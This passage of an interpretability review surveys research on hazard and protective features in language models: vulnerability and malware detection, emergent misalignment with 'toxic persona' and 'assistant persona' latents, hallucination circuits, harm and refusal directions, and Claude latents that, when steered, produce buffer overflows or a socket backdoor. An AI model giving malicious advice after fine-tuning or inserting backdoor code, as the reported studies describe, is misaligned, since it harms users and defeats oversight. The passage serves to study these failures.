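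For each type of flaw, the researchers did this for the 256 heads with the highest probe accuracy. A head's probe rank had almost no correlation with its effect (between −0.07 and 0.02). The head with the largest effect ranked between 64th and 249th, depending on the type of flaw.

These correlations may understate the relationship, because the researchers left out the 768 lowest-ranked heads. For path traversal, even the best heads were poor, so their ranking may be mostly noise. For certificate validation, nearly every head passed 65%, so the top 256 may differ little. Still, a search that stopped at the best few dozen heads would have missed the most influential one every time.

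In the experiment, some heads promoted safe code and others promoted vulnerable code. The safe-promoting heads are protective in that they support safe behaviour in the model itself, but they needn't respond to a check in the text. A head could promote safe code by detecting a risk context, such as a file path that comes from a user, or by detecting a dangerous call and making it less likely. Writing code is also a different task from judging it, so these heads may not be involved when someone asks Llama whether a program is vulnerable, even if they are good targets for steering.

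### Neurons that detect malicious packages

Malicious code is a useful contrast because the harmful part is usually present in the code. A package that steals passwords, for example, has to contain the code that steals them. In *Which Neurons Detect Malicious Code?*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,500 malicious and 1,500 benign Python packages with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They found some MLP neurons that help detect malware and others that inhibit detection.

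Amplifying the facilitating neurons while suppressing the inhibiting ones could raise accuracy. Doing the reverse pushed the models towards giving the same answer for every input. The size and consistency of these effects depended heavily on the model, and each model represented malware detection differently.

The facilitating neurons are natural candidates for hazard features. The inhibiting neurons could respond to signs of ordinary software, which would make them the counterpart of a protective feature, or they could make the answer "benign" more likely for any input. Because the intervention changes both groups at once, its effect can't be attributed to either one alone. The study examines malicious packages rather than vulnerable ones, so it provides evidence about added hazards but can't show how a model would represent a missing check.

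### Sparse autoencoders for Java bugs

Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, looked for informative latents in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B without regard to sign. They scored each latent by the size of its change between the buggy and the patched version of a function:

score = average of |latent(buggy) − latent(patched)|

They then gave the highest-scoring latents to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Selecting latents by this score keeps both hazard and protective latents, but the score no longer shows which is which. It also doesn't require a latent to change in a consistent direction. A latent that rises by 3 in half of the pairs and falls by 3 in the other half gets a score of 3, the same as one that rises by 3 in every pair.

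The best result was an F1 of 0.89, on a dataset with only 90 bugs. A fifth of the data was held out for testing, so the test set had about 36 functions. On 162 bugs that other researchers had inserted, the best F1 was 0.67. A classifier that called every function buggy would get the same score on balanced data.

The two latents the paper illustrates look more like context features than hazard features. One, in GPT-2 Small, is most active where a function joins pieces of a web address. The function's bug is that it adds a slash even when no database name follows, and the fix moves the slash inside an existing condition. The patched function still joins pieces of an address, so a latent that responds to this context could well be active on both versions. The other, in Gemma 2B's first layer, responds to conditional logic.

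Melo and colleagues warn that their latents may reflect superficial patterns, since sparse autoencoders can produce latents that look interpretable even for networks with random weights. They also studied bugs in general, most of them unrelated to security, and didn't separate missing code from wrong code.

### Training an autoencoder to find vulnerabilities

In *SAGE*, Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained the autoencoder itself with labels for vulnerable and safe code. They started from the observation that, in deep layers, the difference between average vulnerable and average safe activations is less than 5% of the size of the overall average. They call this "Signal Submersion", meaning that the model's representation of what the code does drowns out the signs of a flaw.

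A small difference isn't surprising when the flaw is one missing line in a long function. Averaging may shrink it further, because much of the difference can cancel out if a missing length check and a missing permission check change the activations in different directions. Shan and colleagues describe their measure as descriptive rather than causal, so it doesn't identify a vulnerability feature in the model.

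Their method did improve detection. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. These are the results for CodeLlama-7B on three datasets:

| Method | BigVul | PrimeVul | PreciseBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.388 | 0.153 | −0.006 |
| Autoencoder trained without labels | 0.626 | 0.179 | 0.071 |
| Autoencoder trained with labels | 0.787 | 0.238 | 0.105 |

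The large gains are on BigVul, where the test set has 17 safe functions for each vulnerable one. Most of the safe functions can't be fixed versions of the vulnerable ones, so a classifier can also use differences between kinds of code. On PreciseBugs, which tests the method on flaws from after January 2023, even the best score is close to chance.

Shan and colleagues also looked for latents that were clearly active on vulnerable code but not on safe code. About 220 of them, less than 1% of the dictionary, recovered 95% of the method's best performance. These latents may be features of the autoencoder rather than of CodeLlama, so they are only tentative evidence that CodeLlama has hazard features.

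An autoencoder's latent can itself compute something like `ReLU(copy − check)`. Even if CodeLlama represents the copy and the check separately and never combines them, training with labels would reward the autoencoder for subtracting the check from the copy. The resulting latent would be active only on unchecked copies. A developer could use it to detect them, but it wouldn't show whether CodeLlama itself has such a feature.

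The autoencoder trained without labels would be a fairer place to look, since its training doesn't reward finding vulnerabilities. The selection would also need to include latents that are active only on safe code. Shan and colleagues kept only latents that are active on vulnerable code, so they couldn't have found a protective one, and they didn't separate missing checks from harmful lines. If the safe-code latents recovered as much of the performance, the 220 latents would no longer be a reason to prefer the hazard account.

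## Which failures outside code come from suppressed protective features?

So far, this report has discussed danger in the text a model reads. A model can also behave dangerously itself, for example by recommending a crime or inventing a fact. In those cases, any missing safeguard would be in the model rather than in its input, so the relevant protective features are those that support the model's own safe behaviour, whatever the text contains.

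Training a model on vulnerable code doesn't always make its answers to unrelated questions malicious. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul, the dataset behind the Gemma study. As long as the model stayed coherent, fewer than 1% of its answers to unrelated questions were malicious. Training on insecure code that a model had written for the purpose had a much larger effect.

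### Bad advice strengthens malicious personas

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. It can have a side effect called emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to give bad answers on one narrow topic becomes malicious on others. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this by training on insecure code. Wang and colleagues also produced it with incorrect advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, using 6,000 questions for each. After they trained GPT-4o on bad car advice and asked it for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

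To see what had changed inside the model, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the model on the same 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and calculated for each latent

change = average activation after − average activation before

They then steered with the 1,000 latents that had risen most and kept the ten with the strongest control over malicious behaviour. The most effective one, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters and is also active on prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character without rules. Adding it made the original GPT-4o behave maliciously, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave well again. Several of the other nine are active on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

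These latents may explain why narrow training has such broad effects. Strengthening a malicious character is an easy way for the model to fit training data full of bad advice, but that character also behaves badly in other ways. In support of this, Wang and colleagues found that adding the toxic-persona direction to the original model improved its predictions on every bad-advice dataset and worsened them on nearly every good-advice one.

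The misaligned-persona latents therefore act as hazard features for the model's own behaviour. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% by preventing such features from strengthening during fine-tuning, but the misalignment returned when training continued long enough.

### The assistant features that fall

A search for latents whose activation rises can't find a suppressed safeguard. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, Tom Dupré la Tour, a lead author on the GPT-4o study, therefore examined the 1,000 latents whose activation had fallen most instead.

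Researchers added each latent's direction back to the misaligned models at every token. The added vector's length was 0.4 times the median length of the activation vectors. Several of the latents restored good behaviour.

The ten most effective latents have ordinary labels, including explanatory writing, planning advice, supportive advice between peers, the start of an answer in question-and-answer text, and sad news. None of the labels mentions refusing harmful requests. OpenAI interprets many of these latents as parts of the helpful-assistant persona that GPT-4o normally has.

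An earlier result fits this reading. Wang and colleagues repeated the bad-advice training on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. If learned refusals were the main protection, the version without them should have become more misaligned. But when the researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its answers instead of giving it examples to copy, versions of o3-mini without safety training did become considerably more misaligned than those with it.

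The latent that fell the most also restored alignment best. Adding it brought misaligned answers below 1% in all the misaligned models and kept incoherent answers below 1%. Every other latent that restored alignment made the models less coherent. OpenAI calls this latent the "assistant persona" latent because it activates most strongly on the last token of the marker that opens each assistant message. GPT-5 described the models' answers as "clear, neutral, practical advice" when the latent was raised and "creative, abstract, and whimsical" when it was lowered.

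### Why lowering the assistant features rarely causes malice

When OpenAI subtracted the best re-aligning latents from the original GPT-4o, many had only a limited ability to make it misaligned. The misaligned-persona latents could both misalign the original model and re-align misaligned ones.

A simple formula gives the same asymmetry. Suppose a model behaves maliciously whenever this score is above zero:

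malice = persona − assistant

With invented numbers, the experiments would look like this:

| Situation | Persona | Assistant | Malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Original model, assistant feature removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original model, persona raised | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| After training on bad advice | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After training, assistant feature restored | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| After training, persona removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

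Removing the assistant feature from the original model does no harm, because there is no malicious persona for it to suppress. `ReLU(copy − check)` has the same structure, since deleting a length check matters only in a function that makes a risky copy.

Both halves of the formula are needed to explain the results. Lowering the assistant latent in the original model did not make it malicious, so malice is not just a default that the assistant persona prevents. Raising that latent in a misaligned model did have an effect, so the malicious persona is not the only factor. OpenAI concludes that the rising latents drive the misalignment and the falling ones protect against it. In the table, training causes harm only if it makes both changes, because a malicious persona at 1 would be weaker than an assistant feature still at 2. Whether GPT-4o works like that is unknown, and finding out would require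 keeping the assistant latent high during fine-tuning.

However, the asymmetry might arise just because it is easier to return a model to its usual behaviour than to make it malicious. Wang and colleagues needed only 120 examples of secure code to re-align a model that insecure code had misaligned. If almost any push towards ordinary text restores alignment, a latent for sad news could do so without being a safeguard. Steering with random latents in both directions would be a good control. If they also restored alignment much more often than they broke it, the asymmetry would be weak evidence about the assistant latents in particular.

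Subtracting a direction also changes the activations at tokens where the latent is already zero, which may push them to values that normal text never produces. Setting the latent to zero wherever it is active would be a cleaner test of whether the original model depends on it.

A more general problem with ranking latents by how much they change is that the largest changes may be side effects. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) instead estimates how much each latent contributed to malicious answers compared with harmless answers to the same prompts. More of the top 100 latents on this measure could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than of the top 100 ranked by change. Adding the strongest, which the paper calls "provocative", to an aligned model raised misalignment by 53 percentage points. This latent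 is associated with outrage and extreme rhetoric, so it is another active driver of misalignment rather than a suppressed protective feature.

Their measure could in principle also find missing safeguards, which attribution methods usually can't. For each latent, it is roughly

score = −(effect on loss) × (activation − average activation)

Loss is high when the model assigns the malicious answer a low probability, and "effect on loss" means how much the loss would rise if the latent's activation increased. Raising a protective latent makes the malicious answer less likely, so its effect is positive. If the latent's activation is below its average, the last bracket is negative and the score is positive. The score therefore attributes the malicious answer to the latent's inactivity.

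But the method uses only one model. If fine-tuning has lowered the assistant latent on every prompt, the latent's average in that model is also low, so the score will be close to zero. To detect this suppression, researchers would need to use the original model's average.

### The same pattern in open models

GPT-4o's weights aren't public, but an independent group found a similar pattern in open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They compared each one with a copy trained on good advice about the same subject, so that changes caused by the subject would cancel out. Between 17% and 35% of the misaligned models' answers to general questions were malicious.

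In all four models, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, while features for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the assistant's identity fell. Raising a single one of the fallen features could nearly eliminate the problem. These are results for models trained on bad medical advice:

| Model | Feature raised | Malicious answers before | Malicious answers after |
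|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Claims about the assistant's role | 22.92% | 1.67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.74% | 2.50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.50% | 1.25% |

Each test had 240 answers, so the last figure represents three malicious answers. The examples are among the best from roughly 30 candidate features per model. Models trained on bad security advice were harder to repair.

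The features that rise can also have strong effects. Steering Gemma 3 27B with one for harmful jailbreak personas made 62% of its answers malicious, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models with 50 random features each, chosen from those that fine-tuning had changed most, and these almost never caused misalignment. This is good evidence that the persona features are specific, but the control didn't test whether random features can also cure misalignment, as the protective features do. The researchers also didn't lower the protective features in healthy models, so the evidence for the asymmetry still comes from GPT-4o.

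Most of the features that changed had nothing obvious to do with alignment and concerned things like the structure of a conversation. A feature that weakens during harmful training is therefore only a candidate protective feature. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to represent distinct characters. Some assistant features might then weaken as part of a general decline.

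### Claude 3.5 Haiku declines unless something stops it

Studies of emergent misalignment compare two versions of a model, but a protective feature can also be active on one question and inactive on another within a single model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They used a transcoder with 30 million features to draw graphs like Circuit Tracer's.

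When someone asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replies that it can't find a record of such a person. In the graph, this answer comes from a group of "can't answer" features. These get part of their input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, which suggests that the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names also make declining more likely.

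For Michael Jordan, the model recognises the name, and this activates "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replies "Basketball". In simplified form,

can't answer = ReLU(1 − known)

This has the same structure as `ReLU(1 − check)`, the unit that the presumption account proposes for vulnerable code, with recognition in place of the check. The evidence is better here than in Gemma 2 2B because the researchers changed one group of features and measured the effect on the other. When they activated the known-answer features on the question about Batkin, the "can't answer" features became less active and Haiku named a seemingly random sport. When they inhibited the known-answer features on the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes began its reply with a word such as "Hypothetical".

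Fine-tuning seems to have created this default. Without the conversation format, Haiku completes a sentence about Batkin's sport with "pickleball". OpenAI's assistant-persona latent also depends on the conversation format, since it is most active where the assistant's message begins. The two studies examined different models and failures, but in both the protection seems tied to the assistant role.

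Known-entity features can inhibit the "can't answer" features even when Haiku doesn't know the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Several known-entity features were active, presumably because the name was familiar, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited these features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features recovered and Haiku declined to answer.

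The "can't answer" features are protective because they stop the model from inventing things. The invented paper therefore comes from a suppressed protective feature, but the presence of another feature causes the suppression. That other feature isn't a hazard feature, because it is even more active when Haiku correctly answers the question about Jordan. Recognising the name is a kind of check, but not the one this question needs, so the mistake resembles the old OpenBSD flaw, where the code checked one end of a range but not the other.

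Lindsey and colleagues report that they had to steer much more strongly than the features' natural activations to get interesting effects, and that activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. They suspect they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. But Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) provide independent support for the basic idea. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, they had already used sparse autoencoders to find directions that indicate whether a model recognises an entity.

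### Other models may answer by default

Declining by default may not be typical. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions with no definite answer and questions whose supporting text was missing or insufficient. They measured each model's inclination to answer just before its first word:

margin = highest score for a word that begins an answer − highest score for a word that begins an abstention

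A positive margin means the model favors answering over declining. The margin's sign matched what the model did 97.6% of the time. On questions the models should have declined, the margin was positive in 27% of cases.

The margin is a sum of contributions from the attention heads and MLPs, so the researchers could follow it through the layers. On unanswerable questions, the contributions favoured answering for the first 80% of the layers, even when the model eventually abstained. The later layers then pushed towards abstaining, but often too weakly. On this account, the model invents an answer because the warning is active but outweighed, whereas in Haiku something suppresses the warning.

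When the components that promote abstention were strengthened by up to three times, unjustified answers fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but unnecessary abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even at a thousand times their normal strength, these components didn't eliminate unjustified answers, while the components that promote answering could eliminate nearly all unnecessary abstentions.

Removing the components that promote answering flipped 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. This is surprising, because you would expect the models to abstain more, especially if a "known answer" signal normally cancels a default refusal. The label "promote answering" may be misleading, because the researchers chose these components for contributing more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Removing them largely destroyed the models' ability to distinguish the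 two kinds of question.

The two accounts could both be true. The margin counts only what each component adds directly to the output, so if an early default to decline works through later layers, its effect will show up in those layers. The questions also differ, since an unfamiliar name is only one of many reasons not to answer. Still, the simple circuit in Haiku shouldn't be taken as the general explanation for invented facts.

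Recognising that something is unfamiliar may not help a model decline to answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separates questions about invented places from questions about real ones. The same direction makes refusal words less likely and pushes the model towards making something up, although it would look like an ideal protective feature if judged only by its accuracy.

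### Proteins that lose their functional features

With protein language models, researchers know what should be present. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a model such as ESM-2 reads each amino acid as a token. *InterPLM* (2024) showed that sparse-autoencoder features from ESM-2 match many known parts of proteins, such as the sites where chemical reactions take place.

In 2026, *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* used such features to study harmful mutations. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations for normal proteins, then matched the features with biological labels such as "ATP binding site" (ATP is the molecule that supplies cells with energy). Next they looked at variants in which one amino acid differs from the normal protein, and compared each feature's activation with its activation at the same position in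 the normal version. With invented numbers, a comparison might look like this:

| Position in the protein | 101 | 102 | 103 | 104 | 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATP-binding feature, normal protein | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| ATP-binding feature, variant | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The variant silences the feature at positions 102, 103 and 104. The more positions a variant silenced in this way, the more function the protein lost in laboratory experiments that measure the effects of many mutations. The researchers hadn't used any of those measurements to train the autoencoders. In five experiments on kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules, the silencing was concentrated in subdomain IX, a region that kinases are known to need.

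This is probably the most direct evidence that missing features can reveal a danger, but it depends on having the normal protein as a reference. The feature is also zero at position 105, where nothing is wrong, because that position doesn't bind ATP in the normal protein either. Without the top row of the table, nobody could distinguish a broken binding site from a position that never bound ATP.

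ESM-2 reads one protein at a time, and the researchers do the subtraction outside the model, as with the pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions. So the result doesn't show whether ESM-2 itself has a feature for broken proteins.

It also doesn't show that these features matter more than others. A harmful mutation might disturb the model's activations broadly, lowering some features and raising others. Counting the positions where features rise would be a useful comparison. If that count predicted the damage equally well, the size of the disturbance would matter more than the silencing.

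Some harmful mutations make a protein overactive instead of breaking it. A count of silenced positions could miss these mutations, and it isn't designed to detect proteins whose normal function is harmful, such as toxins.

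## Which dangers do models mark with features that are present?

Toxins cause harm through their activity, unlike broken enzymes, which cause harm by failing to work. If models represent danger through features that activate on hazards, those features should be easiest to find in inputs like toxins, where the harmful part is present. Researchers have found such features for toxic proteins, violent and sexual content, and requests for help with crimes. There is much less evidence of features for missing checks and warnings.

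### Toxins in a protein-design model

In *VFUSE*, Yu and Olson (2026) looked for hazard features in RFdiffusion3, a model that designs proteins by removing noise from a rough three-dimensional structure. They used 275 pairs of proteins, each with one hazardous protein and a harmless one of similar length. They added some noise to each structure, recorded the model's activations as it designed a protein around that structure, and used a sparse autoencoder to turn the activations into 12,288 latents.

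In layer 12 of 18, about 340 latents were significantly associated with hazardous proteins, compared with about 70 in layer 6. One was most active at three nearby positions in a viper neurotoxin. Others were active on a monkeypox protein that helps the virus evade the immune system, a plant protein that disables a cell's protein-making machinery, and a toxin from mosquito saliva.

The paper's abstract describes latents that "fire only on hazardous designs", with an AUROC of up to 0.84. That number alone can't show that a latent fires only on hazards. Suppose a latent is never active on harmless proteins and is active on a share *r* of the hazardous ones. When both proteins in a comparison score zero, AUROC counts the tie as half, so

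AUROC = r + 0.5 × (1 − r)

An AUROC of 0.84 gives *r* = 0.68, so the latent would be inactive on about a third of the hazardous proteins. But a latent that is active on every protein, and usually a little more active on hazardous ones, could have the same AUROC.

The latents may also track something that only correlates with danger. The harmless set excluded every protein with a keyword for toxins, virulence or viruses, so a latent for viral proteins in general would look like a hazard feature. Protein families cause a similar problem, because a probe can learn to recognise snake toxins without learning anything about toxicity. When Yu and Olson kept related proteins out of the test set, the AUROC of a probe on the latents fell from 0.877 to 0.817. That is still well above chance, so the model seems to carry some general information about hazards. Early attempts to steer the designs with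 these latents had no measurable effect.

The ESM-2 study found that harmful mutations silence features, while *VFUSE* found that toxins activate them. But each study was set up to find the pattern it reported. The ESM-2 study counted features whose activation fell, and *VFUSE* ranked latents by how well high activations predicted a hazard. The contrast may therefore come from the methods, though it would also make sense for the type of signal to depend on the type of danger.

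### Harmful topics in a chat model

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) catalogued 1,758 latents in the chat model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that relate to pornography, politics, violence or terror. They began with 10,000 pairs of queries. In each pair, one query contained a sensitive concept, and a language model produced the other by removing that concept and changing as little else as possible.

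They kept a latent only if it scored high enough on two measures. Recall is the share of queries with the concept on which the latent is active. Precision is the share of all the latent's active queries that contain the concept. With invented numbers, two latents might compare like this:

| Latent | Active on 100 queries with the concept | Active on 100 queries without it | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
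| Responds to violence | 80 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Responds to harmless content | 10 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The filter keeps the first latent and discards the second, although both distinguish the two groups equally well. So the 1,758 latents are good evidence that features for harmful topics exist, but not that such features are more common than protective ones. Al Atiiq and colleagues' selection of neurons in Gemma 2 had the same bias.

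A reasoning model then wrote a description of each latent from examples of text that activated it. To check the descriptions, the researchers had a model use them to predict which parts of new texts would activate the latent. For the best of the three models that wrote descriptions, the average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.33, so many of the descriptions are only rough guides. About 80% of that model's descriptions scored above 0.2, the level at which the researchers consider them interpretable.

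Many of these latents may represent a topic rather than a danger. A news report about a terrorist attack has the same topic as a plan for one, and politics isn't dangerous in itself. In this report's terms, such latents would be closer to a risk context than to a hazard feature.

A hazard latent can also be almost inactive when the model recognises the hazard. Weng and colleagues asked the model about the main function of 20 pornographic websites and tracked three latents for adult content. The latents generally matched the model's answers, but they were almost inactive for onlyfans.com. The model still consistently identified it as an adult site, presumably using other features. The only evidence that these latents have a causal effect comes from preliminary steering experiments on a few of them.

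### Recognising harm and refusing to help

When someone asks a chat model for help with a crime, a hazard feature could represent the harm in the request, while a separate protective feature supports the refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues reported in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) that models do represent harmfulness and refusal separately. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after fixed formatting that opens the assistant's turn.

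The informative cases are the mistakes, where the model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt, a few tokens later, they resembled those for requests the model answers. The model seems to register harm before selecting a response.

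The researchers also steered the models while asking them to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No". Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model still judged the request harmless.

The second result is weaker than it looks, because the refusal direction may simply promote words that express refusal, as the researchers explain in a discussion below a post also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. "No" is one of those words, so the direction could have kept the answer at "No" regardless of how the model represented harm. The first result doesn't have this problem, because the harmfulness direction moved the answer away from "No".

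Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested the separation on 15 models. They used requests on which two models, A and B, disagree. If a harm score reflects only the request, both models should rank these requests in the same order. If it reflects each model's own decision, A's score should be higher on the requests that A refuses, and B's on those that B refuses. They calculated

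Π = AUROC(A's score, A's refusals) + AUROC(B's score, B's refusals) − 1

This measure is 0 if the two models have the same score. It was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 at the end of the prompt, compared with 0.45 for the probability that the model's reply begins with a typical refusal word. The activations at the end of the request therefore carry a harm signal that depends very little on how the model responds.

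But the signal may mostly reflect wording. On ordinary test requests, every classifier that Mishra and colleagues trained on activations had an AUROC of at least 0.998. They then tested requests worded so that harmful ones sounded more innocent and harmless ones more alarming. On these, the AUROC of Zhao and colleagues' method fell to 0.62 when measured at the end of the request. A simple word-frequency classifier trained on more examples scored 0.75. Linear probes on the activations scored higher, at 0.81, but so did a classifier that used only a general-purpose numerical summary of the text.

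The one clear exception was a group of reworded harmful requests, on which the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than a comparable text classifier's. The probe was ahead in all 15 models. So the models may represent more about harm than the wording shows, but most of what these methods detect could come from words that usually accompany harm.

Results from other studies differ on how separate harm and refusal are. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found them nearly independent in one multilingual model, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 between the harm direction and the change in activations that accompanies a refusal, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, where it could estimate both the harm and refusal directions, their similarity was 0.76 to 0.97 of the maximum possible.

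Part of the disagreement may come from where and how researchers calculate the directions. Models refuse most plainly harmful requests, so at the end of the prompt "harmful minus harmless" is nearly the same as "refused minus answered". In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) used the final token for their harmfulness direction. Removing that direction sharply reduced refusals, so it isn't independent of refusal. But it still separated harmful from harmless requests in languages with little training data, usually with an AUROC above 0.85, although the models refused far fewer harmful requests in those languages. This suggests that models can recognise harm without acting on it, even if the two directions overlap.

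All of these directions have the same sign problem as vulnerability directions. A "harmful minus harmless" direction could reflect a feature that is active on harmful requests, or one that is active on harmless requests and inactive on harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues' steering doesn't settle which, because adding harmfulness and subtracting harmlessness are the same operation.

The answer is clearer with sparse autoencoders, because their latents are usually either active or zero. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. When a user asked how to make an illegal drug, this latent had the largest estimated effect of any on the model's choice of the word "cannot". This result comes from one prompt, and the effect was estimated rather than measured by ablation, but it fits the hazard account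 well, since harmful content activates a feature that makes a refusal more likely.

### Claude 3 Sonnet's unsafe-code latent

The same study, which Anthropic first published in May 2024, contains the best-known evidence for hazard features in code. It describes separate latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for security vulnerabilities, ordinary bugs, and backdoors (hidden ways into a system). The researchers found the vulnerability latent by fitting a linear classifier to latent activations on a small set of secure and vulnerable programs.

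The buffer overflow that Claude wrote when they raised this latent far above its normal range came from one small difference:

```c
char *dest = malloc(strlen(str1) + 1);  // normal
char *dest = malloc(strlen(str1));      // latent raised
```

The string, "Hello, World!", has 13 characters. `strcpy` also copies the marker that ends the string, so the copy needs 14 bytes, and without the `+ 1` the program reserves only 13. The normal program also releases the memory at the end, while the altered one never does.

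This experiment supports the hazard account more strongly than you might think from the words "buffer overflow", because both flaws are omissions. An active latent made the model leave out a safeguard. If hazard features represented only suspicious words and commands, you would expect the model to add something dangerous instead.

Writing a flaw is different from detecting one, though. A model made to write insecure code will leave out safeguards, because people usually write insecure code that way, but the latent may not become active when the model reads code with a safeguard missing. The altered program also lacks a line break in its printed message, which has nothing to do with security. So the latent may have made Claude's code less careful in general, especially since it was set to a strength it never reaches on normal text.

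The latent's other triggers are easy to see, such as abstract discussions of security vulnerabilities, which contain words about the subject, and images of people bypassing security measures. It also responds to vulnerable code, but the cause could be the missing check, the risky operation, or a common style of insecure code. Running the four versions of `store_name` from the 2×2 test through the model would distinguish these explanations.

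The backdoor latent looks more like a detector of things that are present. It activates on discussions of backdoors and on images of hidden cameras and jewellery with a concealed USB drive. When the researchers raised its activation, Claude added code that opened a network connection and sent the user's input over it, and named a variable `socket_backdoor`.

The paper tests the bug latent most thoroughly. The latent became active in Python, C and Scheme when a function that adds `left` and `right` misspelled `right` as `rihgt`, but not when the same misspelling appeared in English directions. It was also active on division by zero, array overflows, and calls that pass text to a function that needs a number.

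Most of these bugs have a visible cause, such as the zero in a division, but the misspelling `rihgt` is an error only if no earlier line defines a variable with that name. To test whether the latent encodes this absence, researchers could add the line `rihgt = 5` before the function. The code would then run without an error, although it might not give the intended result. If the latent became much less active at `rihgt`, it would meet Hesse and colleagues' definition of encoded absence. If it stayed just as active, the odd spelling would be a better explanation.

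Steering shows that later parts of Claude use the bug latent. Raising it on correct code made Claude predict an error message. Setting it to a large negative value on the misspelled function made Claude predict the result the function would have given without the bug.

All of these latents come from Claude's middle layer, and the researchers think they found only a small fraction of the features even there. If a later layer combined a risky copy with a missing check, their autoencoders wouldn't have contained the resulting hazard feature.

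### Text that lacks a warning

A model may fail to detect that advice it reads lacks a necessary warning, or it may omit the warning from advice it writes. Fox and colleagues' clinical notes are an example of the first failure, because models often didn't give a note a lower score when it lacked an important fact. The scores don't show whether the models' activations contained any sign of the omission.

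A language model can have features for absence that don't detect omissions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* lists a feature for words such as "never", "not" and "non-existent". It might respond to a note containing the phrase "no known allergies", which puts the absence into words, but it has nothing to respond to in a note that doesn't mention allergies.

Models also have features for warnings that are present. Vetter and colleagues found latents for safety warnings in Qwen and for polite expressions of uncertainty in Gemma, although they studied what these latents do when a model writes an answer. Such a latent could be inactive when a warning is missing, but the model would still have to represent that this patient needs a warning about this drug.

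Researchers could test that with the painkiller example from the start of this report. They would write four versions of the advice, for a patient with or without liver disease and with or without the caveat. Where they leave out the caveat, they could add a harmless sentence about the liver to keep the length and vocabulary similar. As in the 2×2 test for code, they could tell whether a feature is a hazard feature or a protective one by which version stands out from the other three.

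### Models that leave out what they could report

In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) studied the second failure, in which a model leaves out a danger it could have reported. The title refers to inattentional blindness, in which people concentrating on one task miss something unexpected. In the best-known demonstration, many people counting basketball passes didn't notice someone in a gorilla suit. Shin wrote 64 descriptions of medical scans, each with a small lung growth, called a nodule, and a second finding that could be life-threatening, such as a collapsed lung under pressure.

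When asked to report all significant findings, four models mentioned the second one nearly every time. When asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, they often didn't:

| Model | Mentioned the dangerous finding |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
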